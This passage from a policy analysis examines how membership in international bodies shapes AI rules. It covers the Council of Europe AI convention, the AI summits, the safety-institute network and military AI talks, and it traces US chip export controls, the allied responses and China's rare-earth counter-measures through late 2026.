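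They also address the complaint that they left out bodies that might fill the gap, such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works on the digital divide. They reply that it is a technical agency, not a general organisation for AI governance, and that it would sit near the centre of the map. But they did not code it. Each condition added to a description also makes it less surprising that no other body meets them all.

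### Three predictions about WAICO

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before states signed WAICO's founding agreement. They therefore coded it from Chinese statements of intent, while several of the other cases were negotiated legal texts. Founding statements tend to promise more than treaties deliver, so they left three predictions that others could check:

- Members will mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies.
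- The founding arrangements will set no political or values-based condition for membership.
- Few members will also belong to GPAI.

Two of these lack a necessary baseline. In the UN count, 61% of member states were in none of the seven initiatives, so a body with randomly chosen members would probably have a majority of such states. GPAI's 29 members are about 15% of the world's states, so if 40 states joined WAICO at random, around six would be in GPAI. Only a clearly smaller overlap would suggest that states were choosing sides.

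The second prediction conflicts with Davis's. She expects that if China leads the next enlargement of international organisations, it will favour its friends and set rules that suit its goals. A charter without a values test would not settle which is right, because vague rules let members favour friends. WAICO's treatment of an applicant on bad terms with Beijing would be stronger evidence.

All three predictions are about who joins. Guey and colleagues come closest to discussing influence when they suggest that WAICO will work mainly as a caucus, where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums. Testing that would require comparing drafts instead of counting members. If the caucus works, wording that members agreed on in Shanghai should survive into UN texts more often than wording the same states had proposed on their own.

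## Case study: bodies that write AI rules

The Council of Europe's AI convention offers the best evidence on whether membership lets states shape rules, because its drafts are public and participants have described who asked for which changes. For most other texts on AI, outsiders know only which governments wrote them and which signed later.

### Written by a few, signed by many

In 2018 the OECD brought together about fifty experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to draft principles for AI. Its member governments adopted them in May 2019. Basu and Sherman (2020), in *Two New Democratic Coalitions on 5G and AI Technologies*, describe these as the first multilateral AI principles that governments signed. The signatories included non-members such as Argentina and Brazil. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD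 text. China accepted wording from an organisation it does not belong to, but it probably gave up little, because the principles call for goals such as transparency and accountability in very general terms.

The OECD's definition of AI is better evidence, because the drafts of a treaty show how it was adopted there. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) had its own definition, which covered any "algorithmic system" that used methods derived from statistics or other mathematics. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition. By December the Council of Europe's negotiators had replaced theirs with the OECD's, almost word for word, and it is now in the final treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports, from interviews with participants, that companies taking part in the talks had asked for this. Japan and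 the United States have no vote in the Council of Europe, but both had a full say at the OECD, so their OECD membership gave them a part in writing the treaty's definition.

The Global Partnership on AI was a French and Canadian idea. Basu and Sherman write that the United States was sceptical at first, fearing duplication and bureaucracy, and dropped its opposition in order to counter China's authoritarian uses of AI. The partnership started in June 2020 with the G7 countries and others including India, Singapore and Slovenia, but without China or Russia. It produced research rather than rules, so its members had little text to shape. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, which gave non-OECD members such as India an equal footing there. This may be India's main gain from joining, although it came two months after the OECD finished revising its principles.

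The G7 worked faster and in a smaller group. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process in May 2023, when Japan held the chair, and by the end of October published guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Japan launched the Friends Group the following May, too late for its members to affect the wording, but they might still influence how the code works in practice. In 2025 the OECD began publishing reports in which companies describe how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. But most of the Friends have no leading AI developer within their borders that they could press for better reports. The G7 negotiated the code in private, so it is hard to say how much Japan gained from chairing the talks.

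### The Council of Europe convention

Each of the Council of Europe's 46 member states had a vote in the committee that negotiated the convention. Observer states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, could speak and propose wording but not vote. Anyone without observer status needed every member's consent to take part. China, India and Russia were absent. Companies and campaign groups had 68 representatives in the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

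Hoxtell's interviewees named the European Commission and the United States as the two dominant participants, though neither is a member of the Council of Europe. The Commission spoke for the EU's 27 countries, which have 27 of the 46 votes. The United States had no vote, so the convention is a rare chance to see what a powerful state can get without one.

Their main dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them by default, with each country free to opt out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies acting for them, unless a country opted in. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported that Washington had pushed for this since the first day, with British, Canadian and Israeli support. Two drafts and the final text show what happened to this provision and two others.

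| | July 2023 draft | December 2023 draft | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | The committee's own | The OECD's | The OECD's |
| Private companies | Same rules as for public bodies | Three options, two with softer duties for companies | A duty to address risks from companies, by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Only exceptions that existing law already allows | Four options for special treatment, each mentioning international law | Exempt, on the "understanding" that states respect international law |

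The committee's chair proposed the July wording on companies before governments had discussed it, so it does not show what most members wanted. By the time the Council of Europe (2023) published the December draft, governments were divided. One option kept the same rules for everyone. Another applied the convention to public authorities and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" over companies. A third covered everyone but let states address the risks from companies "progressively".

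The talks stalled at the January 2024 session. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Negotiators finished the text in March, and Hoxtell concludes that the American approach prevailed.

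The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted supports most of that conclusion. A government can decline to apply the treaty's principles to companies, and it can change its mind at any time. But it still has to "address risks and impacts" that arise from what companies do, and declare publicly how it will do this. Hoxtell credits the Commission with the requirement for a public declaration. The United States had asked for a treaty that covered only public bodies. It didn't fully get that, but it got far more than a participant without a vote would normally expect. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full.

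The United States lost on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU's members had just insisted on excluding national security from their own AI Act, and they did not give the Commission a mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States had no less power on this question than on companies, but the Europeans held a firmer position on security than they did on companies, where they were willing to trade.

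The drafts also cast doubt on a victory that Hoxtell credits to civil society, the statement that exempt security activities respect human rights law. Three of the four December options exempted these activities only "if" states conducted them in line with international law. The final text exempts them "with the understanding that" states do so, which sounds more like an assumption than a condition. Campaigners may well have saved the reference to human rights law, but the final wording is weaker than in those three options.

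The drafts list options without the names of the governments behind them, so attributing the options depends on leaks and interviews. The evidence on companies is good, because press reports at the time match Hoxtell's interviews two years later on who wanted what. Hoxtell cites two interviews for the American position on national security. Former negotiators also have an incentive to describe the outcome as their own work.

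### Why the threat worked

A state's threat not to sign a treaty is powerful if the others badly want its signature and it can do without the treaty. Both conditions held in early 2024. The Commission and several EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about a strict text. They also gave up little by conceding, since the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. The Biden administration had no law from Congress that would let it regulate AI companies generally, so its claim that it could not accept a duty to do so was credible. The concession mainly hurt people in countries without a law like the AI Act.

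The Europeans got less in return for their concessions than they expected. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The wording that helped win its signature will still apply to everyone who joins. Other governments wanted the same wording, so some of it might have survived without American pressure. Still, a state that makes permanent concessions for a signature risks losing the signatory's support after its next election.

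Formal membership will matter more from now on. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and the database lists no other ratifications. The treaty needs five to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state and is joining in place of its 27 countries, so those three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. San Marino's ratification would count as much as the United Kingdom's.

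Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet to interpret it and consider amendments. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), adopted by the EU's national ministers, sets the aim of getting the EU 27 votes at these meetings. If all 21 signatories ratified and the others had one vote each, the EU would control 27 of 47 votes, a majority. The rules of procedure require consensus, so another party could block this. In that case the Commission is to propose that the EU's countries join individually, which would presumably bring the same votes. The United States will have no vote unless it ratifies.

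How far the American clause weakens the treaty will depend on the parties' declarations. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Norway has also promised to apply them to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". So far only the EU's declaration applies the Act, although Agence Europe quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, celebrating the first signatures by saying "Europe's AI Act is going global".

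### Summits where the host chooses

A summit has no permanent members. For a few months, the host decides whom to invite and usually drafts the text, which gives it power over the wording.

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over objections from some members of the governing party. It argued that a serious discussion of AI risk had to include the leading AI powers. China signed the summit's general declaration, but it was not part of the smaller group of governments and companies that agreed the next day on testing new models before release. That agreement was the one that came closest to giving governments access to models.

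The signatories have changed at each summit since. At Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

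France published its statement even though the United States refused to sign it. Refusing to sign had worked much better for the United States in the Council of Europe, where negotiators wanted a treaty that would eventually bind the country. France wanted American support too, but its statement had no legal force and could go ahead without it. The United States also didn't offer an alternative text for others to accept.

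At New Delhi in February 2026, the United States signed again, as did China, and some 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration is voluntary and concentrates on wider access to AI and its economic benefits. India, which joined Pax Silica the same week, may have written it that way to bring the United States back. But India has long preferred development to regulation, and the text might have looked much the same without American pressure. A stricter early draft would support the first explanation.

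The summits' themes also followed the hosts' priorities. Britain stressed extreme risks, France stressed open and sustainable AI, and India stressed development. That fits the argument by Turobov and colleagues that power lies in convening. But a host's influence is brief, as Britain's emphasis on safety had largely disappeared from the title and text within two summits.

### The safety institutes

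The founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, who met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members did not need an institute to join, since Australia announced its own only a year later. China was not a founder and set up a separate body in February 2025.

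The network's main work is joint testing. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first exercise, on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had released for download. They wanted to see whether different institutes would get comparable results from the same tests, and found that small differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Taking part helps a small institute learn how to test and gives it a say in shared methods.

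However, membership does not appear to bring access to unreleased models. The American and British institutes got that access through their own agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone could download Llama, so Kenya did not need to belong to the network to examine it. Being the developer's home government, or a partner the developer chooses, seems to have mattered more for the terms of access to frontier AI than belonging to the network.

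The names have changed along with American and British priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The order of events suggests that the two strongest members led and the rest followed. But the effect on other members' policies was limited, since Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. Today the network compares and publishes testing methods, but has no authority to approve a model or stop its release.

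### A seat for everyone

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies whose membership rules differ from those of the other bodies in this case study. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, including the many states that took part in none of the seven initiatives the UN's experts counted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from the same country, who serve in a personal capacity and not as government representatives. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

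The United States refused to support the panel here as well. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition did not change the outcome because the Assembly needed a majority, not a consensus. The opposition was also new, as Kerry and colleagues point out that the United States and China had supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI not long before.

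The majority won control of a fairly weak instrument. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue's meetings, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, will mainly produce co-chairs' summaries. A state such as Zambia can participate fully there, but it has little binding text to influence. The panel also needs information that American companies hold about frontier models, and a UN vote does not oblige them to share it.

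### Military AI

Rules on military AI began with a text from the strongest power, the United States, which published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023. It wrote the declaration before seeking endorsements. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including many American allies but neither China nor Russia. Partners may have had some effect on the wording. The first version included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, which was gone from the version that other states endorsed in November 2023, after Washington had begun consulting others. Comparing the two versions does not show who wanted the commitment removed.

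The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of conferences called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States and China both supported the call to action at the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023. At Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both declined, and only 35 of the 85 governments present signed. The American and Chinese refusals did not prevent other governments from adopting the text but may have made them less willing to, although many had their own reasons to hesitate.

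The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time, give every participant much more power to obstruct. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Support for binding rules had been growing. By November 2025, 46 states considered the draft then under discussion a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, a page by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In March 2026, Al-Monitor reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law was enough.

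Before the November 2026 meeting, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

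The majority got a deadline, but the opponents kept a binding treaty from becoming the agreed goal. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the United States, since Russia could have blocked a stronger text alone, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The consensus rule also gives Panama the same veto as the United States, but only the objectors gain from using it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries are the ones that have the technology.

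Technology matters more to what the majority can do if the Geneva talks fail. The majority could move to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* points out that 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons there, more than the 126 that then belonged to the Geneva convention. The majority could also write a treaty among willing states, as governments did with the ban on landmines, which Basu and Sherman present as the work of a successful coalition. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban.

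In either place, the roughly 100 states could probably get the wording they want. But Kerry and colleagues argue that guardrails for military AI depend on the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible without them. A treaty without the main producers would mostly bind countries that do not build these weapons. It might still make the weapons harder to sell or use openly, as the landmine ban arguably did. The more likely that seems, the less the United States and Russia gain by holding out in Geneva.

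## Case study: chip export controls and the ranking of allies

American rules on chip exports rank other countries by how freely they may buy, and Washington has changed that ranking several times since 2022. The changes give some evidence that alliances, matching export controls and money have all helped states get better terms at times, but so has the power to retaliate, which requires no coalition.

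### CoCom and Wassenaar

The United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty. Its membership eventually grew to 17, with every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods. A government that wanted to let one of its companies sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto the request.

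Norway could formally block an American sale in CoCom, but the United States objected most often, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it opposed almost every exception for exports to the Soviet Union. It also had leverage outside the committee. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland tightened their own controls to keep easy access to American technology, although they had no vote on CoCom's lists.

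The allies won at least one important dispute with the United States. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, a court in The Hague told the Dutch subsidiary of an American firm to honour its contract, and the administration withdrew the ban within five months. The allies won mainly because they had legal authority over the companies and several of them used it at once; their votes in CoCom mattered little.

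CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later with Russia as a member. Under CoCom, the most restrictive member had the advantage because it could block a sale. Wassenaar needs consensus only to change its control lists, so the least restrictive member has the advantage because it can block a new control. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, few governments expected it to approve controls that might hurt it. In 2024 the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and several EU countries adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools without waiting for Wassenaar. The veto Russia held as a member lost much of its value once other members were willing to act without agreement on the lists.

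### The controls of October 2022 and their foreign reach

The United States restricted China's access to AI chips without waiting for any group of countries to act. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the tools to make advanced chips, to China. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover those too.

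American law can reach goods made abroad in two ways. First, a foreign machine normally falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, and BIS can lower that threshold. The second way, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product is made. When TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan with American software and equipment, the chip counts as subject to American rules even if it contains no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so this rule gives Washington a say over almost all advanced chips. Farrell and Newman consider this kind of legal authority necessary for using a chokepoint.

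In 2022, however, BIS applied the second rule to chips but not to most foreign-made chipmaking tools. American toolmakers lost Chinese orders, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still take them. Washington could either persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls or extend its rules to their companies' machines.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to match

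The Dutch government had withheld permission for ASML to ship EUV machines to China since 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration. The new talks were about deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in Washington but never published it.

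Japan's controls came into force on 23 July 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment for cleaning, coating, heating, printing, etching and inspecting chips. Exporters face simpler procedures when shipping to 42 friendly countries. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and cover ASML's newer DUV machines and some tools for depositing thin layers of material. Neither government named China in its rules.

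What Washington offered is hard to establish because the understanding is secret, but the threat is easier to identify. In October 2023 BIS extended its export controls to two older DUV models that the Dutch had left uncontrolled, if the machines contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. It exempted machines from countries with an equivalent control of their own. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the two models to its own control list, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences.

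The Netherlands had real but narrow influence in this episode. It delayed the wider controls by about a year and kept the right to decide on individual machines, but it lost the power to choose which machines to control.

That right mattered more after December 2024, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools from any country. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. This suggests that matching US controls helped countries gain an exemption, though political closeness must have counted as well, because the 33 also included countries such as Latvia, which makes no such equipment.

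The American threat brings the three-state bargaining example closer to the case in which one state can enforce the denial alone. Dutch and Japanese agreement then helps the United States avoid a dispute and makes enforcement somewhat easier, but it is no longer essential.

### South Korea and the stalled "Chip 4"

In March 2022 the Biden administration proposed a chip partnership between the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, soon known as "Chip 4". The South Korean government hesitated because China and Hong Kong bought around 60% of the country's chip exports, and Samsung and SK hynix made a large share of their memory chips in Chinese factories. An official forum that included Taiwan was also likely to anger Beijing. Senior officials first met by video in February 2023 and discussed warning each other of shortages. The group never published a set of rules and gradually became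 inactive.

Samsung and SK hynix obtained good terms even though South Korea had not adopted controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones. In October 2022 BIS let the two companies bring American tools into their Chinese factories for a year, and in 2023 it made the permission open-ended. Washington had its own reason to be lenient, because a shortage of Korean memory would have hurt American buyers.

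In August 2025 BIS announced that the "open-ended" permission would end that December, and replaced it with approvals that the companies must renew each year. The Korean companies therefore depend on approvals that a foreign agency can withdraw, whereas a Dutch official decides on an ASML licence under Dutch law. Matching controls might have put South Korea on the list of 33, but the comparison with the Netherlands is imperfect, because the Korean factories in China made South Korea far more exposed to Chinese retaliation.

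### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration made the informal ranking official. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training).

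The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen favoured partners could buy chips almost without limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect refusal. All other countries faced caps.

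BIS set the caps in "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the caps translate into chips as follows.

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit | Roughly, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
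| Country that signed a security agreement with Washington | Twice the country cap | 100,000 |
| Company that passed an American security review, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Companies from the favoured countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the favoured group and could put no more than 7% in any one middle country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A middle country could therefore host a large data centre, but the owner would often be a foreign company that could not expand there beyond the 7% limit.

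The choice of the 18 is rare evidence of how Washington ranked its partners. Davis and Pratt's finding that alliances ease entry only partly holds here. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 12 (39%) were in the favoured group, compared with six of the remaining 160 or so states (about 4%). NATO members were thus much more likely to be favoured, yet 19 of them, including Poland, ranked below neutral Ireland. Most of the favoured countries were rich and had a significant technology industry or a close intelligence relationship with the United States. BIS published general criteria, such as safeguards against smuggling, but no score that a country could calculate for itself.

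The rule also split the EU, with ten members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle. This set up a nearly ideal comparison between Spain and Portugal, which share a currency, a customs union and most of their technology law, because the rule gave them different access to chips. If data centres had then moved from Lisbon to Madrid, rank would have been the likely cause. But the rule never reached its compliance date, so the case offers evidence about how governments reacted to their rank but almost no evidence about how rank would have affected them.

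Poland's government quickly objected to its place in the ranking. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One reason BIS gave was harm to relations with countries downgraded to "second-tier status".

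EU membership gave Portugal and Latvia, two of the 17, a much louder voice than they had alone, but the EU's complaint may have had little effect of its own because industry and the new US president were stronger forces against the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that both industry and allies protested, and Nvidia had attacked the rule from the start. The new president was also undoing much of his predecessor's work.

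### Deals instead of tiers

The same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which the Diffusion Rule had put in the middle group. The Emirati plan called for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts. Its terms included Emirati investment in American data centres as well as the security standards that Weymouth describes.

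In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under the Diffusion Rule's measure, each permit was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s, more than the rule would have allowed an entire middle-tier country over three years unless the buyer had passed a security review. Neither country had joined the favoured group, but both had money, energy and a willingness to keep the chips away from China.

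Bilateral deals gave the Gulf states more hardware than the tiers would have allowed, but less certainty. The Commerce Department decided on each permit individually, and the permits came six months after the announcement. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country at least knew its cap. Bilateral deals suit governments with something large to offer, which most middle-tier countries lack.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a third arrangement, the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular foreign markets, and the Commerce Department chooses which packages qualify for diplomatic help and government loans. Under the order, foreign governments are customers and have no vote on the packages or on who may buy them, though a country that can also buy from Chinese suppliers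 can bargain over price. The programme fits Weymouth's description of blocs in which governments and companies act together.

### China's counter-leverage

China has answered American and allied controls with controls on minerals, often within days. The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June 2023, and on 3 July China announced licensing for gallium and germanium. The United States issued new rules on 2 December 2024, and China banned exports of both metals to the United States the next day. China evidently had measures ready, but the timing does not prove that each step caused the next, since such rules take months to prepare.

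The best evidence that Chinese pressure could change American export controls comes from autumn 2025. At the end of September, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October, China announced its widest rare-earth controls, which also covered some foreign-made products. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended its October controls for a year from 10 November, and BIS suspended its new ownership rule from the same day until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

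Rare earths may also have helped reopen the Chinese market for AI chips. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the administration reversed that decision three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks about rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had been lobbying for the reversal, so it is uncertain how much China's leverage contributed.

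On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate pause in the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers now runs until 27 January 2027, though sales to the American military remain illegal. Neither pause lifts the licence requirement that China has applied to seven other rare earths since April 2025.

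America's partners are badly placed in this contest. The April 2025 licences apply to buyers everywhere, so carmakers in other countries suffered from a dispute that was mainly between Washington and Beijing, and the two governments then settled it between themselves. A state that matches American controls risks Chinese retaliation, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese arrangement seems to have given the country a place in the talks that might end it.

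### Have the controls led China to make its own?

A coalition formed to deny technology to a target loses its purpose if the target learns to do without that technology. The evidence on whether this can happen differs between chips and the machines that make them.

Chinese suppliers have taken over much of the home market for chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, a news analysis, judges that it was already too late for Nvidia when its H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, arrived in August 2026. The Chinese government contributed to this by requiring its own import licences. James reports that American licences were thought to let each Chinese company buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Because import restrictions account for part of the Chinese suppliers' market share, that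 share is weak evidence that their chips are as good as Nvidia's.

Demand has not disappeared either. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that exports of H200s had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in the following quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese production also remains low, if the estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites is roughly right.

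China is further behind in chipmaking machines. SMIC surprised many observers in 2023 by making a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei, but it used imported DUV machines. Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by the end of 2025, but it was still years away from commercial production. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML earned nearly a third of its revenue in China last year, so Dassen has a strong incentive to say this, though he could still be right.

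Nobody can observe how far China would have come without the controls, and its government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese companies customers they could not have won otherwise, while denying them the equipment to serve those customers well. Washington can therefore still hurt China by refusing it the best technology, but it now gets less in return for offering second-best technology.

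### The rules in December 2026

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed most of it, including the caps and the list of 18, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the legal power behind the caps and the list remains.

| Buyer | Rule for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
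| Most countries, including Germany, Poland and Japan | No licence for ordinary sales |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others that needed a licence before 2025 | Licence |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence, except for buyers with an American parent company |
| China | Case-by-case decisions for chips up to about the level of the H200, probable refusal for stronger ones |
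| Data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Licence |

The rule in the last row closes a gap in the export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore train models on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The new limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, which is very small by the standards of frontier AI.

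The Commerce Department judges that the five newly listed countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Singapore is on the list even though it had become one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica eleven months earlier. Its government defended the country's rule of law and is discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told its operators to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

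BIS used a procedure that let the rule take effect before the public could comment. According to its announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, so a foreign government that lobbied only the Commerce Department would not have reached the people who wrote it. The exception for American-owned buyers also weakens the host countries. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Johor, a Malaysian data-centre hub, while a Malaysian competitor there waits for a licence.

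The US terms for exporting chips to China date from January 2026, when the Federal Register (2026) set out conditions for case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Customers in allied countries have no such protection against delays, so a Dutch or Japanese buyer could in principle wait longer because Nvidia was filling a Chinese order.

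Congress may soon change these rules again. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which is not yet law and includes three measures on chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, expects the bill to ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

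It also contains a version of the MATCH Act. According to Stanciuc, the act as introduced in April would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. The act would put into law the threat behind the 2023 negotiations and direct it at the two governments that cooperated then.

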